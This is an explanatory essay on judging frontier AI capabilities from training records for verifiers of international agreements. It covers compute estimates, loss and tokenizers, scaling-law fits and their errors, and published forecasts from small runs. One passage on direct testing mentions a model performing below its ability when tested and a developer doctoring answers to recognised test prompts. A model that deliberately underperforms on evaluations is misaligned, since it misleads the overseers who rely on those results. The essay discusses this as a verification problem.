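# Inferring frontier AI capabilities from training records instead of direct testing

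## What a training record contains and what a verifier wants from it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, which covers all later training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The training record is what both stages leave behind: accounts of the computing power used, curves of the model's errors, code, lists of data, saved copies of the unfinished model and logs from post-training.

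Companies rarely publish their training records. But in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released a history of the company's pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the same measure to set shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), responded in December with Anthropic's own curve and a list of reservations in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Their exchange raises the older question of how much anyone can infer about a model's abilities from the way its developer trained it.

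The question matters most to a verifier, the party that checks what a developer or a state claims about its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this role to a government body or third party, and calls the other side the "Prover", who wants to demonstrate compliance and may be lying. If the two sides have agreed to limit models' skill at, say, breaking into computer networks, the verifier has to find out whether a given model exceeds that limit.

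### Why not just test the model?

Where direct testing works, it is better than any inference from training records. But a test result describes what a model did with particular prompts, tools and time. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, takes skill and access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on Anthropic's release of that model, points out that the UK's AI safety institute had apparently tested it with very shallow access, and that users with more time and later techniques might well find dangerous abilities that such a tester misses.

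A dishonest developer can make direct testing even less reliable. Baker and colleagues note that a developer might recognise the tester's prompts or internet address and return doctored answers, though they add that recognising a test may be hard. The model may also perform below its ability when tested, if training has left it with that tendency. Even if the developer is honest and the model tries its best, a verifier whose own AI is weaker than the model will struggle to write tasks hard enough to find the model's limit, or to grade the answers. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the score no longer shows where its abilities stop.

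Training records offer an indirect way to assess a model's capabilities, and proposals for AI treaties already assume that inspectors would see some of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists transcripts of large training runs and chip activity logs among the records an inspection could cover. It focuses mainly on whether inspectors could catch a hidden or oversized run. Baker and colleagues concede that even after confirming that a model took fewer than X operations to train, a verifier still needs a separate analysis to tell whether that limit addresses the relevant danger.

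### Compute, parameters and tokens

Compute is the easiest part of the record to check against the physical world, because AI chips are specialised and fill large buildings. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

Training records usually list compute in chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database with one line per job, and gives a made-up sample. One line records a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and lists the names of the training script and the data mix. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the job achieved. For a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of peak, the total is 96,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or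 about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The achieved fraction is the main uncertainty in this estimate. At 30% the same job comes to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and at 50% to 1.7 × 10²³.

The other route starts from the model. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its tokens are the words and word-fragments into which software called a tokenizer cuts the text. With N parameters and D training tokens, pretraining compute is roughly

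C ≈ 6ND.

The 6 comes from counting. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use this rule, which they credit to earlier work on scaling. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so

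C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

They intended Chinchilla to match the budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³, so the rule's estimate for Chinchilla is within about 2%. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, which is about 12% too low. The rule ignores parts of the calculation that do not scale with parameter count. In "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N has to mean the parameters in use. *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, also lists complex architectures as a difficulty in estimating compute.

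A verifier with both chip-hours and model dimensions can estimate training compute from each and compare the totals, which is a decent reason to ask for both. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines under the EU's AI Act lets developers estimate compute from either hardware or architecture. Developers have to count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Their estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to the same outlet's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

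Perhaps 30% is good enough for a legal threshold, but for judging ability the larger problem is that even an exact compute total, C, leaves much undetermined. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute in training, yet Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The difference came mainly from how Hoffmann and colleagues had divided the compute budget between parameters and tokens, which a record giving only C would not show.

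### Loss, and the trouble with tokens

Loss measures the result of pretraining more directly. It is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and it also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model, reading from left to right, gives the correct words these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

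| Correct next token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.90, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 2.48. Perplexity is the exponential of that, about 11.9, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among twelve equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor of this sentence would have a loss of zero, but no model reaches zero on real text because real text is never fully predictable.

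Changing only the tokenizer could split "chocolate" into two tokens, "choc" and "olate", with probabilities 0.025 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.02, so the sentence is as likely as before and the total is still 9.90. But the total is now divided by five tokens, so the loss drops 20%, to 1.98, even though the model has not improved. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to limits based on perplexity partly because two models of identical capacity can have very different reported losses when their vocabularies differ. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the company's published figures may not correct for the change.

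The cure is to divide by something the tokenizer cannot alter. Bits per byte converts the total from natural logarithms to bits and divides by the length of the raw text:

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes).

The chocolate sentence has 23 bytes, counting spaces. Its total of 9.90 nats equals 14.3 bits, or 0.62 bits per byte under either tokenizer. Measuring in bits also helps explain Pachocki's remark that a predictor and a compressor are equivalent. Stored plainly, the sentence takes 184 bits, and an ideal compression program using this model's probabilities could reduce it to about 14.

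Loss in bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. A model may predict legal prose well and Python badly. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, Paloma, that measures fit on 546 domains of English and code because fit on one held-out sample may not extrapolate to others. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's loss history as covering 13 models on one fixed dataset taken from the company's own codebase. That history allows comparisons among OpenAI's models, but not with another company's loss on different text, even if both are in bits per byte.

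The loss curve, which plots loss against tokens processed, can also mislead a verifier. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, as a run goes on, and much of the late fall in loss depends on this. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long run is higher than the loss of a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point. A verifier who reads a value from the middle of a curve will therefore underestimate what a model trained properly to that length could do. This would make an upper bound on capability too low, so the verifier needs the learning rate schedule as well as the curve.

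### Data, checkpoints and post-training logs

Loss and compute don't show what data the model was trained on. Two runs can match in N, D and C while one contains twice as much computer code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) varied the share of code while holding the total volume of data constant, to see which abilities changed. A list of the training data lets a verifier ask how the mix affected a real model's abilities, and it can also reveal material that doesn't belong in an ordinary training run.

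Checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saves at intervals during training. Unlike the other items in the record, they are working models that a verifier can run. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, uses checkpoints from a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters to measure how next-token prediction, text generation and task performance change during training. A verifier with that kind of access could recompute the loss on text of its own choosing, which would resolve most of the comparison problems above. Developers will be least willing to grant this access, because anyone holding a checkpoint can use the model.

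The records described so far cover pretraining, but much of what users notice in a modern model comes from later training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so a model's abilities can improve greatly even if its loss history is flat. The record of this stage is a log of scores over the course of the run. Microsoft (2026) published one for its model MAI-Thinking-1, plotting results on competition mathematics, hard programming problems and real software repairs during reinforcement learning. Such logs are close to ordinary test results and share their weakness, which is that they cover only the tasks the developer chose to measure.

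Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge, but that the harness, the software that connects the model to tools and keeps it working, is what lets it apply what it knows. No training log contains the harness, and somebody can write a better one after the record is closed.

Outsiders' access to training records varies widely. European authorities can already request a limited version. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form*, parts of which the Commission's AI Office can demand by stating a legal basis and purpose. The Decoder lists the form's subjects as architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy use, which doesn't include loss curves or checkpoints. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D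 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even those who saw that evidence found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. A verifier may well see a much fuller record than the public, which would then have to trust the verifier's interpretation.

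### Forecasts and bounds

People who say that records "predict capabilities" can mean a point forecast, a lower bound, or an upper bound. A point forecast is a best guess at a score. A lower bound is a claim that the model can do at least this much, and an upper bound is a claim that it can do no more than this, each with a stated chance of error.

Point forecasts suit planning. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted a general rating from a model's release date, then used that rating to forecast future scores on software, cybersecurity and AI-research benchmarks. It gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. A testing institute needs this kind of forecast to decide which tests to build before next year's models arrive, and it can tolerate some error in either direction.

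A lower bound on a model's capabilities is enough to trigger a precaution. If a rule requires strict security for any model that can break into a hardened network, one successful break-in is enough to show that the rule applies, whatever else the model can do.

To clear a model, a verifier needs an upper bound on its capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. A developer may contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A list of tests the model failed is weak evidence for that, for all the reasons that make testing hard. The developer has to argue that no reasonable effort would have elicited greater capabilities from the model.

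Even when a model's forecast score is well below an agreed limit, there can be a substantial chance that the model exceeds it. Suppose a verifier uses training records to forecast a score of 60 on a hundred-point test, and the limit is 70. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in past forecasts, the 95% upper bound on the score is about 76, and there is a 16% chance that the model is over the limit. These figures also assume that the new model resembles the old ones on which the verifier checked its method, which is the assumption most likely to fail at the frontier.

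Whether to accept a 16% chance depends on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If the verifier flags a harmless model, the damage is usually recoverable. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, followed by focused investigation and more intrusive checks. Only the emergency measure, switching off computing clusters during an inquiry, has a high economic cost. Missing a dangerous model can do permanent damage, because by the time anyone notices, the model may have done its harm or its owner may have gained the advantage the agreement was meant to prevent. Wasil and colleagues ask for early warnings because of this risk.

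A miss is therefore worse than a false alarm, so the verifier should flag even models that are probably fine. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the verifier should flag a model whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%. It would flag the model in the example, even though the best guess puts that model 10 points below the limit. If the forecasting error were halved to 5 points, the chance of a violation would fall to about 2%, and the verifier would not flag the model. When errors are wide, a cautious verifier will flag nearly every model near the frontier, which developers will not tolerate for long.

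## How theory links compute, loss and task scores

Researchers usually predict a test score from a training record in two steps. First, they use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to predict loss from compute. Then they use a curve fitted to other models' scores to predict the score on a particular task from that loss. The first step has more theory and data behind it, but any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, where it can become much larger.

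### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls as language models and their training runs get bigger. (Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, is the same researcher who replied to Pachocki for Anthropic in December.) They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they split each compute budget well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

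L ∝ C^(−0.050).

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, in this case about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for parameters alone (exponent 0.076) and for training tokens alone (exponent 0.095).

A pure power law predicts that loss will keep falling towards zero, which is impossible for real text, so these laws had to fail at some point. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas would begin to contradict each other at a compute budget of roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Chinchilla, trained two years later, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within that range.

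The 2020 laws were also a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and training data. They implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning rate schedule for all its models, which made short runs look worse than they should have. A scaling law can fit many runs closely and still be wrong because of a mistake in how those runs were set up.

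Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the separate laws with one formula for parameters N and tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, however long the training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Mathematical results for much simpler networks and for the training algorithm suggest exponents of about 1/2. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated lower exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, along with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

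For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

For Gopher, which has four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, the same constants give a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. Compared with the smaller model, Gopher's size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03, but its shortage of data raises it by 0.09, which is why the smaller model performed better on a similar compute budget.

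### How firm are the constants?

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The colours gave each run's loss to within about 0.01. The published constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as members of the original team later confirmed.

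The re-estimated formula is

L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is for the same kind of text as the original. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains another fit, to runs on a collection of web text called C4. All of these versions give a loss for a model of Chinchilla's dimensions:

| Fit | E | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
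|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| The same fit before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 text | 1.869 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.02 |

The C4 figure differs partly because the text differs, so the difference is not evidence of error. For the same reason, a verifier cannot apply constants derived from one company's data to another's.

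The totals in the other three rows agree to within about 0.05, but the parts that make them up differ, and this matters more as models grow. With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens, the published constants give a loss of 1.81 and the re-estimate gives 1.89, so the gap roughly doubles. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same kind of problem with the formula itself. The formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but its forecasts get worse as the predicted run's compute gets further from that of the fitted runs.

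The original error bars are more worrying than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require around 600,000 training runs, and their own range was about fifty times wider. The cause was again the fitting program, which had barely moved from its starting values. An upper bound based on the original range would have looked much more certain than the data justified. Nobody caught the mistake for two years, even though the paper is one of the best known in the field.

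### What compute alone implies

A verifier may know C but not how the developer divided it between N and D. The formula is still useful, because for any C there is one division that gives the lowest loss. The best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as

D/N ∝ C^((α − β)/(α + β)),

a relation that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the formula. If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the best ratio hardly changes. The re-estimated constants put it at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is also the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. (Their published constants implied about 70, an inconsistency that should have been a warning.)

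So C determines the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given method and data. Dividing the budget badly leads to a higher loss. This is the closest the theory comes to the kind of upper bound a verifier needs, but holding method and data fixed is a serious limitation because developers improve both all the time.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the re-estimated formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided well between model size and training data, lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. If the verifier's estimate of compute is off by 30%, the margin European guidelines allow, the predicted loss changes by only about 0.007. Even that small error may matter, because task scores can depend steeply on loss.

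### From loss to a task score

Suppose a test consists of multiple-choice questions with four options. A model with a high loss guesses and gets 25%. As the loss falls the score rises, and eventually it levels off near 100%. The usual choice for such an S-shaped path is a logistic curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the highest score the curve reaches. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use this curve, which they take from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. They prefer to measure L on the test's correct answers, in bits per byte, rather than on general text. They still predict L from N and D with a Hoffmann-type formula, fitted separately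 for each test.

To see how errors grow, take a test with no credit for guessing (b = 0, a = 1) and a steepness of k = 30 per unit of loss. These are illustrative values. At the midpoint the slope of the curve is k/4, or 7.5 per unit of loss. An error of 0.01 in the predicted loss therefore moves the predicted accuracy by

7.5 × 0.01 = 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. With four-option questions, where the score can only climb from 25% to 100%, the same error moves it by 5.6 points.

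An error of 0.01 in the loss is realistic. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each test varied across the last ten checkpoints of a single small model. The standard deviation ranged from 0.0007 bits per byte on the steadiest test to 0.0115 on the noisiest. The published and re-estimated Hoffmann constants disagree by more than this, giving losses for Chinchilla that differ by almost 0.04. On a curve this steep, that gap is enough to move a predicted score from 50% to 75%.

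Away from the midpoint the curve is flatter, so the same error changes the predicted score less. Where the predicted score is 5%, an error of 0.01 moves it by only about 1.4 points. But this calculation assumes that L₀ is known, so a predicted score of 5% on a dangerous task may not be safely low. Suppose a model's loss is 0.10 above the estimated L₀, which gives a predicted score of about 5%. If the true L₀ is 0.10 higher than the estimate, the model is at the midpoint and scores 50%. L₀ is hard to estimate when every model in the sample is still near the bottom of the curve, because a wide range of values will fit their scores about equally well.

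The logistic shape is itself a guess. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, supplied logistic curves with the true loss, so that the step from compute to loss could add no error, and the predicted accuracies were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. Some researchers would rather skip the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict a score Q directly from compute with

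−log Q = A/C^α,

where A and α are different for each test. They report smaller errors than with two steps, and blame the two-step method for compounding its mistakes, whereas Bhagia and colleagues found that going directly from N and D to a score did much worse.

### What an average leaves out

When the loss is measured on general text, there is a further difficulty, and better curve fitting won't remove it. The reported loss is an average over perhaps millions of tokens. If a share w of those tokens bears on some skill, then

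L = w × (loss on those tokens) + (1 − w) × (loss on all the others).

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an understanding of software vulnerabilities, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The typical probability it gives to the right token rises from 5% to 37%, which is a large gain in skill. But the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. By the re-estimated formula, a model of Chinchilla's size would get the same fall from less than 1% more compute.

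Average loss is still a fair guide to individual skills if they tend to improve together. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data, and loss on each fell roughly in step with loss on the original kind of text. But those models were all trained on the same data. A developer who adds a large amount of security research to the training mix can improve one skill far more than the rest, and the relation between average loss and that skill will then differ from the one in earlier models.

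Even for models trained on very similar data, loss and task scores are only loosely related. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, including its mathematics problems. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that on the MMLU exam Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics (32% to 37%) and formal logic (33% to 36%). Chinchilla was ahead in 51 subjects, and because single subjects have few questions, chance may account for some of the reversals. The difference in loss correctly predicted which model would score higher overall, but it could not guarantee the result in any one subject.

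Two models can also reach the same average loss in different ways. For example, a test text might have just two tokens, one requiring knowledge of chemistry and the other of French. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. So does a model that gives the French token a probability of 1 and the chemistry token 0.25. Hu and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and they tested it by training a small network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network's error was 44% lower than that of the logistic curves, but only about a tenth of that improvement came from the token losses. Most of it came from giving the network each model's earlier scores, which are themselves results of direct testing, and letting it learn the shape of the curve.

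### How a smooth gain can look abrupt

Many tasks require a model to get a long series of tokens right. A program with one wrong symbol may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, show what this does to scores. If the loss per token is L, the typical probability of a correct token is p = e^(−L). If a task needs n correct tokens in a row, and each is right or wrong independently of the others, then

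chance of success = pⁿ = e^(−nL).

For a task that needs 30 tokens:

| Chance each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of completing the task rises from 4% to 74%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the number of wrong tokens was falling steadily. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden gains seen in real models can be explained this way.

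The formula does not hold exactly because, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede, tokens are not independent. A model that has chosen the right method will tend to get the whole answer right, and one that has chosen the wrong method will make many errors at once. A verifier therefore cannot reliably use the per-token accuracy of a model that still fails the whole task to calculate when it will succeed. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 per token. If all its errors fall in one attempt out of ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. If every attempt contains exactly three errors, it never succeeds. An average of 0.90 is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 90%, and a ceiling of 90% is too high to show that a model is safe.

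Even that ceiling applies only if there is a single correct answer. Many different programs can solve the same task, and a model may give a low probability to the solution in the answer key while often producing a different one that works. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success further. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 4% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. That chance may be more relevant than the single-attempt rate for somebody trying to break into a computer network, who can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

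### What theory leaves open

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. They compared them to the laws of gases, which physicists used long before they could derive them from the motion of molecules. Some of that derivation now exists for loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that words far apart in a text have less to do with each other than neighbouring words. Suppose that the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−r). In a sample of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance that grows as D^(1/(2r)). If the uncertainty that longer context could still remove shrinks as n^(−s), the loss above its floor falls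 as

D^(−s/(2r)).

Both r and s are properties of the text, so Cagnetta and colleagues could estimate them and predict the exponent without fitting anything to the scaling curve. The prediction matched the loss curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. It applies when the amount of training data limits performance, and it assumes that models quickly learn whatever the available data allows.

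*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a power law for limits on model size from the uneven frequency of words, but for a toy model that predicts each word from only the previous one. The paper describes first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, since different ranges can have different slopes.

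All of these results concern the average loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide changes in what models can do. Krajewski and colleagues, whose formula does not use the loss, also say they cannot explain the mechanism behind it. No accepted theory derives the loss at which a given ability appears, so researchers have to estimate L₀ and k in the logistic curve, and they can do so only from models that already do part of the task. If no tested model has shown an ability, they have no data to fit, and even an accurate loss prediction cannot set an upper limit on that ability.

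## Experiments that predict a large run from small ones

A developer can test most directly whether training records predict scores by forecasting the results of its own model. It trains a series of small models, fits curves to their results and writes down a forecast for a much larger one. It then trains the large model with the same methods and data, and compares its results with the forecast. These conditions are close to ideal for forecasting, because the developer knows the full training recipe and usually chooses the tests. Even so, the forecasts range from excellent to useless, depending mostly on whether they are for a loss, an average of many scores or a score on a single test.

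### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models that had each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Here b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The final loss fell very close to the curve, though OpenAI showed this on a chart and gave no figure for the error.

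A second forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law,

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

and extrapolated it from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. This time it registered the forecasts before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which it chose to plot. Most of the others came out almost as well. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

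This success is limited to some of the problems and to the average logarithm of the pass rate. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It also excluded the 15 hardest problems from the six groups. People usually quote the average pass rate, which can differ widely between models with the same average logarithm. A model that passes one problem 1% of the time and another 100% of the time has an average pass rate of 50.5%. A model that passes both 10% of the time has the same average logarithm, but its average pass rate is 10%. Even a perfect forecast of the average logarithm can therefore leave the average pass rate very uncertain.

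OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, so a verifier who extrapolated from them would have underestimated GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could repeat any of these forecasts, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data.

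Meta disclosed more in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its largest model had 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs used for the forecast. Meta used the two-step method, measuring loss on a test's correct answers. It published the result for ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and reported that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, again giving a chart but no number.

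For the second step of this forecast, Meta supplemented the small runs with its older Llama 2 models, which had used far more compute and so helped determine the upper part of the curve. The Llama 2 models had a different data mix and tokenizer, but this seems to have had little effect on the forecast's accuracy in this case.

### Forecasts with published errors

Open research projects work at a smaller scale, but they publish their forecasting errors. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. From a handful of small runs totalling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that took 300 times as much compute, with an error of 0.7%. The forecast held even though that model was trained on about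 640 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that make the best use of compute. Developers often train this way because a small model costs less to run.

Forecasting test scores took more evidence. Gadre and colleagues used 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP of small runs, about a twentieth of the target's compute, to forecast the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They forecast its average over 17 tests and its rate on some individual tests. In the table, ARC-Easy contains simpler science questions than ARC-Challenge, LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage, OpenBookQA covers elementary science facts, and HellaSwag involves choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Each figure is the gap between the forecast and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

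| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model gets 30% of its questions wrong, a forecast that misses that rate by 80% is off by 24 percentage points. Averages are easier to forecast because misses in opposite directions cancel. The 0.05% error also involved some luck, since it rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues removed the largest of the small models from the fit. An average of everyday tests is also of limited use to a verifier, because the agreement being verified is more likely to limit one particular skill.

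Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual tests. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of data for each size. They used these to forecast the scores of two open models from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took 3.2% as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3% as much as training the 13-billion-parameter one. Over eight tests, the forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. They were within a point for both models on the MMLU exam, but off by 10.4 and 11.1 points on ARC-Challenge.

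Noise explains much of this difference. Forecasts tended to be worse on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated more from one checkpoint to the next (the correlation was 0.82). Forecasters can measure this noise before the large run starts, which gives them some warning about which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues left two tests out of their main set because of this noise.

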